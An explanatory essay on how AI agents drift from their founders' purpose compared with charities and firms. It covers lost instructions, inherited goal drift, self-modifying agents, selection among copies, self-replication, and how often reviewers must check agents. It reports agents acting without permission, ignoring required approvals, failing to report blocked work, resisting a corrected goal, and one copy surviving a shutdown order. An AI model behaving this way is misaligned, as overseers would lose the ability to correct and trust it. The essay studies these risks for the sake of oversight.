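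An agent that loses a restriction can break it immediately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when a user told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In their wider tests, mostly on small or older models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When a separate program collected the instructions and added them to each summary, over 90% were kept.

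An instruction can also survive in name only. In simulations by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewer correctly found that a document needed approval before anyone could send it. The hand-off note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, so the next agent acknowledged that it was missing and tried to send the document anyway. Agents working from weakened notes chose a forbidden action 85% of the time. When the researchers put the full requirement back, none did. (In their longer chains, one model wrote all the steps in a single response, so those are weaker evidence about separate agents.)

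Information also gets lost on its way up, as Williamson expected. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), one model told another to look up economic figures on the World Bank's website. The site blocked the second model, which didn't report this, and the first model kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A founder that reads only its agents' reports could easily conclude that they had tested every well when they hadn't.

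### Drift in a stock-trading game

All these losses involve an agent that no longer has its full instructions, but researchers have also measured drift in agents that kept theirs throughout. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first such measurement by having language models manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and the available stocks made it impossible to do both. The model could buy and sell stocks each simulated quarter, and in the main test it also received news and emails that favored the other goal. A client might complain about poor returns, but nobody told the model to change its goal.

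The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plain prompt to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with a plain prompt to minimize emissions. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some degree. The researchers found signs that models copied patterns in their own record more as it grew longer.

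Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a score that depends on what the fund currently holds:

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\,\frac{S_t-M_t}{B_t}.$$

Here *S*ₜ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal at time *t*, *M*ₜ is the money in stocks that suit the other goal, and *B*ₜ is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in suitable stocks and 1 if it is all in the others. A fund with $80 million in suitable stocks and $20 million in the others scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. A model that corrects its holdings can bring its score back to 0.

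Under similar pressure, the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, adopted the drift and mostly made it worse. Versions that reason before answering did better, but several seemed to recognize the right goal and still failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

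Some of this drift may come from misspecified instructions. In a related test, models often invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also had trouble recovering until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The effect varied a great deal when the researchers moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, so the size of the drift in the trading game is weak evidence of how much models would drift in other jobs.

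Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who needs to correct an agent. A model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers changed its system prompt to tell it to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A founder who rewrote such an agent's instructions after noticing it had gone wrong might find that it went on as before.

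### Newer models and inherited work

Models released later in 2026 still have some trouble with inherited work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over from a weaker model that had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, a model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of the time, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. A model can fail this test through careless checking, without adopting the weaker model's aims, but the weaker model's lapse still continues under its successor.

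A model's training also affects which way it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against values such as security and privacy, but kept to instructions that agreed with those values. Violations tended to increase as the context grew, especially under pressure. This roughly matches the mathematics of retelling, with the model's trained values in place of a person's prior expectations. A founder will probably see little drift if the instructions suit the model's habits, but might see more if, for example, the agent is told to publish the names of farmers with polluted wells.

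### What the next agent should read

A founder could have every agent pass its full record to the next, which would preserve the restrictions that summaries lose. But the record also contains the previous agent's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through simulated shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. For example, a large model that had inherited a small model's shopping record mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small model did.

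Summaries reduced this effect, but whether they improved task completion depended on which model had written the record. When a large model took over from a small one, it completed 30% of the remaining tasks with a summary and 24% with the full record. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 15% with a summary and 29% with the full record. For an agent that may have drifted, the first case is probably the better guide, because the founder wants to get rid of that agent's habits.

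These findings suggest treating the purpose and the experience separately. The harness can insert the founder's exact words into every new context, so no agent has to learn its purpose from another agent's account. Agents can get facts about the wells directly from the test results, and the previous agent's reasoning can stay in an archive for anyone who needs to investigate. A charity can't separate the two nearly as well, because a new director learns the purpose and the habits from the same colleagues.

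If founders do this, drift through retelling should begin much less often in AI-built agents than in charities, and it should be easier to compare an agent's conduct with the original instructions. Drift then begins mainly through a long record. Newer models resist this drift better when the record is their own, but they can still continue a lapse that another agent began. Resetting the agent helps only if its notes don't bring the drift back. In the earlier example, weekly resets kept the agent off purpose on 0.4% of days. If its notes carry the drift across nine resets in ten, the average lapse lasts more than two months, and the agent is off purpose on about 6% of days.

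## Self-replication and selection among copies

Resets and stored originals can keep a single agent close to its purpose, but an agent that starts copies of itself can drift in another way. Suppose some of the agents looking after wells test the remote wells and others skip them. If the agents that skip them save money and spend it on starting more copies of themselves, skipping will become more common, even though no agent changes its habits. Biologists call this selection, and it happens whether or not anyone intends it.

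Kuipers believed that a kind of natural selection already pushes corporations toward accumulating wealth. That pressure seems rather weak, because institutions are very bad at reproducing. If it were strong, AI-built agents would only be joining a process that has always affected firms and charities.

### Why firms hardly evolve

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why no excellent firm has cloned itself across the whole economy. Some firms stay much more efficient than others for years. If they could reproduce as bacteria do, the descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago would now run everything and be losing ground to even better mutants. In practice, a spin-off often lacks what made its parent good, and an acquired firm keeps its old character. Even a firm that stays intact struggles to preserve its culture as it grows.

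Gwern argues that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that firms have only the first two. Firms vary a great deal and some go bankrupt, but they are made up of people, and nobody can copy people. A bank can open a subsidiary with the same name and rules, but not with the same staff. Gwern thinks the Medici bank's troubles 500 years ago were strikingly similar to those of banks today.

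Franchising is a partial exception. McDonald's gives each new franchisee a menu, a kitchen layout and a detailed manual, so the restaurants are similar enough that customers know what to expect. Local changes sometimes spread. In 1962 Lou Groen, who ran a branch in Cincinnati, began selling a fish sandwich because many of the neighbors were Catholics who did not eat meat on Fridays. Jim Delligatti introduced the Big Mac near Pittsburgh in 1967. Executives looked at the sales and put both sandwiches on menus across the country. A branch doesn't found other branches, so any habit peculiar to it stays there unless headquarters adopts it.

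The chip maker Intel went further. It had found that a process that worked well in one factory often produced more faulty chips in the next, so it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!" Engineers setting up a new factory had to reproduce everything that might affect the process and needed a very good reason to change anything, even to improve it. This worked, presumably because a chip factory depends more on its machines than a bank does. But Intel could copy only what it already knew how to do, and it still fell behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC in the late 2010s.

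### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that says how much selection to expect. In words, the average value of a trait changes in each generation by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, plus whatever change creeps in during copying. Let *z*ᵢ be the trait of agent *i*, *w*ᵢ the number of copies that agent leaves in the next generation, and Δ*z*ᵢ the average difference between those copies and the agent itself. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

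$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w},\,z_i\right)+\operatorname{E}\!\left[\frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i\right].$$

The covariance measures selection. The other term covers everything that goes wrong (or right) in passing the trait on, including drift through retelling.

Suppose half the agents test remote wells (*z* = 1) and half skip them (*z* = 0). Each tester has the resources to make two copies, and each skipper three, so the testers' share falls from 50% to 40% in the next generation. The equation gives the same result, because the relative numbers of copies are 0.8 and 1.2 and the covariance is −0.1. If poor summaries also cause 5% of the testers' copies to skip the wells, the copying term contributes another −0.02 and the share falls to 38%.

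One lesson Yudkowsky draws from the equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) is that only relative success counts. A gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species from extinction becomes no more common, because everyone without it survives too. Similarly, if one agent's honest records persuade a district council to keep funding all the agents, the dishonest ones benefit equally, and honesty won't spread as a result.

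Another lesson is that competition for limited resources is not enough to make things evolve. For selection to build complex adaptations, Yudkowsky requires all of the following:

1. There are things that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Some reproduce substantially more than others.
4. The same characteristics stay linked to reproduction.
5. Distant descendants still closely resemble their ancestors.
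6. New individuals often replace a large part of the population.
7. All this continues for many generations.

Firms vary, and some have more spin-offs than others, but they do badly on most of the other conditions for selection. Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren don't much resemble it, selection can build on about four generations at most. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage has the 768 generations it needs to spread, after which another gene can build on it. Yudkowsky estimates that even with perfect copying, corporations would be no more than ten generations old.

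Bankruptcy removes bad firms, which Yudkowsky compares to the way short-lived stars are harder to find in the night sky. New stars do not inherit long life from old ones, so selection does not make later stars last longer. People thought up most of what is complicated about a firm, and its survival adds very little information. Gwern similarly argues that bankruptcy is hard to learn from, because a company makes millions of decisions before it fails and nobody can tell whether the cause was the accountant, the city it chose or the government.

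Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that firms pass on a great deal, including staff, documents and software. One cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who argues that business plans replicate, not firms. This seems partly right, since firms can copy each other's ideas without anyone founding a new firm. But another reader doubted that people copy business plans accurately, and a third pointed out how few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after half a century of advice from W. Edwards Deming and others. Overall, selection probably eliminates institutions that run short of money more than it produces new kinds of institution.

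### The same conditions for software

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel borrows an argument from Gwern and concludes that AI firms will evolve because they consist of software. If an AI version of some entrepreneur were unusually good at building hardware companies, one could make a hundred copies and give each $100 million to work in a different industry. Whole teams could also be copied, and the most successful would become templates for new firms.

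Software agents certainly meet the first of Yudkowsky's conditions, and they can meet the fifth better than any animal. A generation can last a day or less, so many generations are possible, but it is less certain that agents will be replaced. A population that doubles every day soon runs out of computers, and from then on selection needs some agents to stop so that others can start. Agents on a fixed computing budget would provide that turnover if they were short-lived, but not if each ran for thirty years.

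Selection needs variation. If every copy is exact, all the agents have the same *z*, so the covariance is zero and nothing evolves, however fast they multiply. Yudkowsky describes a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, to keep self-copying nanodevices safe by preventing them from evolving. Each device's instructions would be encrypted so that an error in a single bit would scramble all of the instructions. Each new device would also get a copy of the original instructions, so a mistake made while assembling its parent would normally not be passed on.

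An AI founder could do something similar by having the harness refuse to start any agent whose instructions differ from a stored original. Yudkowsky notes one gap in the nanodevice scheme: an assembly error that reproduces itself, as a prion (a misfolded protein) does. For example, a robot arm that fails to attach some atom might build another arm with the same fault. Yudkowsky doubts that such faults would much affect how fast a device reproduces. An agent's notes look like a more serious gap, because a copy can start with unaltered instructions and still pick up bad habits from its parent's notes.

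Selection therefore needs copying that is good but not perfect. Suppose ordinary agents just replace themselves, while a variant leaves 1 + *s* copies, of which a fraction *f* keep the variant trait. The variant spreads only if

$$(1+s)f>1.$$

A variant with a 3% advantage spreads only if *f*, the share of copies that keep the trait, is above about 97.1%. If 3% of copies lose the trait, the variant slowly disappears. In Liu's puzzle worlds, a correct rule survived from one note to the next 87% of the time, and at that rate a variant would need an advantage of about 15% to spread. At the other extreme, if a million agents each make one copy per generation and one copy in a billion has an error, a variant of any kind appears about once in a thousand generations. Charities are mostly copied too inaccurately for selection to accumulate changes, while exactly copied agents produce too few variants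 for selection to act on.

### Agents that change themselves

But founders will often want agents that learn, and learning supplies the missing variation. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from early 2026, describes agents built on OpenClaw, a free program that gives a language model a lasting character and job. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one of these agents from another. An agent can edit that text, and its copies inherit the edits.

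The post argues that if such agents ever spread without anyone in charge of them, the ones that spread best will become common, and will tend to become better at spreading and more inclined to do it. Text suits this process unusually well because an agent can usually still work after somebody rewords a paragraph of its instructions, whereas most random changes to a computer program break it. Two agents can also combine their files, while animals of different species, such as cats and dogs, cannot combine their genes. The weights of a large model are more than a million times bigger than these text files and much harder to alter usefully, so selection would probably act on the text first. The post expects harm on the scale of computer viruses, not a catastrophe.

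*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changes when agents improve themselves by retraining their own models, saving memories, collecting tools or reorganizing how they work together. The agents were trying to get better at ordinary tasks, whereas in the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers chose bad training examples.

In one experiment, an agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved the strategies it learned. With access to those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, even though its weights had not changed. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Models that trained on tasks they had invented also became less safe. Researchers checked them every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline.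 A computer-operating agent that had avoided phishing sites clicked on them after it trained itself.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves the interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones most similar to the current case. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent notices that customers who get refunds are happy and starts offering unrequested refunds. In another, a medical agent that has had good results from reassuring people suggests deep breathing to someone who has been shot. The researchers gave leading models of the time 40 such cases with invented histories. In more than 60% of cases, several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the good record over the one that served the person.

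The Price equation applies here too, although there is only one agent, because its memories multiply. The agent reuses memories of actions that earn praise, such as offering refunds. A charity's staff also learn what pleases people, but a new employee at another branch doesn't start work with all their memories.

These results are limited because the models are old and refusing harmful requests is not the same as keeping to a founder's purpose. The invented histories also made the wrong lesson easy to learn. A context full of advice on finishing coding tasks might make almost any request look like another coding task, and that effect would be sudden rather than gradual. But the experiments show that, even without an attacker or a copying error, agents can acquire differences that selection could act on.

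### One step can be enough

Yudkowsky's conditions are for complex adaptations, but one reader argued in a comment that drift may not need them, because a simple defect can also spread. For example, nanodevices might be designed to copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If an error removes that circuit from one device, its descendants will keep copying, and soon nearly all the devices will lack the circuit.

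We can work out how long this takes. If a variant copies itself *r* times as fast as the rest, its odds (its share divided by everyone else's share) are multiplied by *r* in each generation. Starting from one in a million, it reaches half the population after about

$$n=\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln r}$$

generations.

| Variant's copying rate | Generations to reach half | At one a day | At one every 20 years |
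|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 20 | 20 days | 400 years |
| 3% faster | 467 | 15 months | 9,300 years |

Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations is larger because it covers a gene's spread through a whole population. A variant with a slight advantage also tends to die out by chance while it is rare. A single variant with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of lasting. Under the usual model of random reproduction, one that copies twice as fast has about an 80% chance.

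Yudkowsky argued that replicators would use up their resources within a few generations and then stop evolving. This is a good argument against slow, cumulative selection, but it is less reassuring if a limit on replication fails, because a single device can have a million descendants after 20 doublings.

A missing limit may also be much more common than one in a million. Suppose a founder tells its agent to start one helper in each district and then stop. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often omit restrictions like "then stop." If 1% of the agents lose the limit and therefore copy themselves twice as fast, they make up half the population after seven generations. A limit written into the harness would not get lost in a summary, so this one seems worth adding to the short list of rules that belong in code.

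### Whether models can copy themselves

So far the founder has controlled the computers that the copies run on. A model that could copy itself elsewhere would escape any limit in its harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports results from RepliBench, which tests the skills needed for this. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two did better at the early stages than at the later ones, and the tests were simpler than the real world. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

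Models have improved since then. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that the research group Palisade found models can copy themselves to other machines without human help. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in October 2026. Small models could manage the many separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in a simplified test with some of the security removed. Anthropic warned that small models might replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

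Self-replication probably matters more for correcting drift than for starting it. A model that copies its own weights exactly creates very little variation in them. But ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". A charity that goes wrong has an address and a bank account, but agents scattered over other people's devices might have neither, and their founder would be unable to reach any that did change.

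### What a copy counts as

Most copies will probably run where somebody has agreed to run them, and people can then decide what standing a copy has. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that human institutions never had to settle this, because nobody could copy a worker. They describe three possible rules:

- **New supplier.** The copy becomes a separate participant in the market. It owns its skills, takes on its own tasks and keeps what it earns.
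- **Temporary executor.** The original's owner licenses the skill. The copy does one task, has no account and then disappears, and the owner gets the payment.
- **Successor.** The copy inherits its source's standing commitment but not its money or later history. Each task creates one duty for the whole family of copies, and whichever member performs it discharges the duty for all and gets paid.

Gurney and Morstatter ran a simulation in which 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their planning software served eight customers with 64 tasks. The work, how it was done and its timing were identical under all three rules. But the new-supplier and successor rules each produced 40 economic participants, with 16 of them sharing duties under the successor rule, while the temporary-executor rule produced 24, plus 64 short-lived executors. Every task succeeded and the providers started with no money,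 so the simulation did not test what happens when a shared duty goes unmet or when there are savings for a copy to inherit. They say the simulation has no bearing on incentives or efficiency.

The simulation did not cover selection, but the rules could affect it greatly. If copies are new suppliers and can spend their earnings on more copies, any behavior that earns money will spread, including skipping the remote wells. Successors start without their source's money, which would slow the spread, but they can still pass on their habits. Temporary executors leave no descendants. Selection among them stops as long as each starts from the original and nobody saves its notes, so temporary execution looks like the safest rule for a founder that mainly wants to prevent drift. However, the executors can't pass on anything useful either. The helpers that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were close to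 temporary executors, but they shared notes.

### Who chooses which copies multiply

According to *The Selfish Machine*, the researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that AI systems will have no desire for power because they are not products of evolution. An essay with the same title summarizes the opposite view of Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on AI risk, who thinks competition among companies and armies is already subjecting AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish.

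Both views leave out how much depends on who does the selecting. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with foxes from fur farms, allowing only the tamest to breed. By the sixth generation, some of the cubs were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. A founder that chooses which agents to copy can likewise select those that keep to the purpose, provided it can tell which ones do.

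Some of Belyaev's foxes also had floppy ears and curly tails, which nobody had selected for, though the farm foxes may already have had some of these traits. Exact copying makes such side effects larger. If a founder runs a hundred agents and replaces them all with copies of the one that produced the best reports, that agent's other traits all go from 1% of the population to 100% in one step. Patel's plan for turning the most successful firms into templates has the same weakness. By contrast, a charity that promotes its best tester changes one job and leaves the other testers as they were.

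A thousand exact copies that cannot pass on what they learn should drift no more often than one agent, so replication alone doesn't make drift more likely. Drift becomes more likely when copies inherit notes or edited instructions and something other than the founder's purpose determines which copies multiply. Under those conditions, AI-built agents are probably more exposed to selection than any charity has been.

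Correction can then make things worse. Suppose a founder finds that its million agents have drifted and orders them all to shut down, but one has lost the instruction to obey such orders. Only that agent survives. If it and its descendants each copy themselves once a day, there will be a million agents again in 20 days, and none will obey the next shutdown order. Doctors face a similar problem when an antibiotic kills all but the resistant bacteria. A founder that controls the computers can avoid this without the agents' cooperation by erasing the machines and starting again from the stored original.

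## Machine speed and the time between reviews

A founder can erase its agents and restart them from a stored original, but only after somebody notices that they have gone wrong. Until then the agents keep working, and they can do a great deal of work between checks.

Institutions are slower than AI agents because the people in them are slower. Arbital notes that a corporation has no basic speed advantage over its own staff, since adding people doesn't make any of them think faster. A charity with ten times as many testers can visit ten times as many wells at once, but each tester still needs as long as before to decide what a strange reading means, whereas an agent may need only a few seconds.

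Running an agent faster increases how often it departs from its purpose per day, but not per decision. If an agent departs once in 100,000 decisions, doubling its speed means the departure happens in half the time, while the next review may not come any sooner.

### A model of the review interval

Let *h* be the chance that a decision departs from the founder's purpose, *r* the number of decisions per unit of time, and *T* the review interval, which is the time between two occasions on which someone able to intervene checks the work. The expected number of departures before the next review is

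$$h \times r \times T.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that *h* is 1 in 100,000 for both the wells charity and an agent doing the same job.

| | Decisions | Time between reviews | Decisions between reviews | Expected departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 50 a working day | 60 working days | 3,000 | 0.03 |
| One agent | 10 a minute | 90 days | 1,296,000 | 13 |
| One agent | 10 a minute | 5 hours | 3,000 | 0.03 |
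| 100 agents | 1,000 a minute | 3 minutes | 3,000 | 0.03 |

The agent is exactly as faithful as the charity, but it needs a review every five hours to drift no more between reviews than the charity does. A hundred such agents together need one every three minutes. Reviewers would also have less time for each decision. A person who spent all their working hours examining the charity's decisions would have nearly ten minutes for each one, but only six seconds for each of a single agent's decisions, even working day and night.

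The formula leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way. It counts departures as separate slips, whereas drift tends to compound. Suppose that the first departure sticks, so that every later decision is off purpose until somebody reviews the work. The average share of decisions made off purpose is then

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-hrT}}{hrT},$$

which is about 1.5% for the charity and 92% for the agent with a review every 90 days. That agent goes wrong after about a week on average, and nobody looks for another twelve. Evidence of the mistake also arrives at the same pace for both. If villagers take a week to complain about a bad decision, the charity will have made 250 more decisions by then and the agent about 100,000.

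On the other hand, the formula treats all decisions as equal. Many of the agent's 14,400 decisions a day will be tiny, such as which file to open, while the charity's 50 may include whether to close a well. If a hundred of the agent's decisions equal one of the charity's, and *h* applies to the larger unit, the agent expects about 0.13 departures in 90 days instead of 13. That is still four times the charity's figure, but no longer 430 times. The formula also ignores severity, so it counts skipping a well for a month the same as declaring a poisoned one safe.

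An agent that looks after wells has to wait for vans, laboratories and the seasons, which limits how much harm its speed can do. Speed matters more for an agent that acts inside computers, such as one that trades stocks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

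Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked that the new code was on every server, and no written procedure required a check.

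On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading because it received no signal that the orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, costing Knight roughly $10 million a minute.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw very large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

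Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The old code did what its authors had written, so this was not drift, but it shows how speed can make an ordinary mistake worse. A technician forgot one server out of eight. If clerks had been filling the 212 orders by hand, somebody would probably have questioned the trades long before there were 4 million of them. A review every five hours would have been useless to Knight. It needed a limit that stopped the orders automatically, which is another rule that belongs in code.

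Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for the 2012 failure more than fourteen months after it happened. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain of this kind of delay in *Law at the Speed of AI*, where they write that the law answers such questions slowly and in retrospect.

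### How long agents work alone

How often people review an agent depends partly on how long they think they can leave it alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a related quantity, the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

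A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish in much less than 27 hours, and a team of agents like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem can work on a thousand parts of a job at once. A person who plans to check after "a day's work" may therefore need to come back within the hour.

The time horizon estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time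 horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's reports and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks.

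People still step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But the amount of work to supervise is growing very fast. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's use, measured by the text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, an increase that nobody could match by reading more.

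### Whether reviewers keep up

Software companies have the best evidence about this, because they record who reviewed what. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They eventually did, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

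| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

When review work increased, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The amount of careful attention reviewers gave seems to have stayed the same.

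It's unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and follow-up fixes gave no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. These measures would also be poor at detecting drift, since people reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and an agent that slowly stops visiting remote wells may not cause a visible failure for years.

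Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Across all contributors, pull requests written with AI got less review than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so a few very productive people may account for most of it.

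Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce people's review work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Afterwards, their maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each. Bots also submitted more and larger changes. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments on the changes they reviewed were valid, which also takes time. The survey found no sign that AI review had solved the problem of review volume, though developers with too much to review may be the most likely to try it.

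### Reviewers as fast as the agents

Reviewing can speed up along with the agent. An automated reviewer can examine every decision as the agent makes it, and it doesn't become lax from fatigue. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of departures, the expected number that go unnoticed before a person looks is *m* × *h* × *r* × *T*. For the agent in the example, the expected number of departures in 90 days is 13. To bring the unnoticed number down to the charity's 0.03, the reviewer can miss no more than about 0.23% of them.

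That is a demanding standard. Watching other processes seems to be one of the things agents do best. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks. Judging whether conduct still serves a purpose is probably harder than checking on a training run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

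Speed also doesn't help with blind spots that the reviewer shares with the agent. If 20% of departures fall into these blind spots, 2.6 of the 13 will get through, so the reviewer and the agent should be as different as possible. Some checks need no judgment and can be ordinary code. For example, a program could have compared the orders leaving Knight's router with the orders entering it.

If the reviewer wrongly objects to one decision in 500, it will raise about 29 false alarms a day, or 200 for every real departure. A person who reads them all will soon expect the next one to be false, and might treat them as Knight's staff treated the 97 emails. It would be better for some alarms to pause the agent automatically, as long as a pause does little harm.

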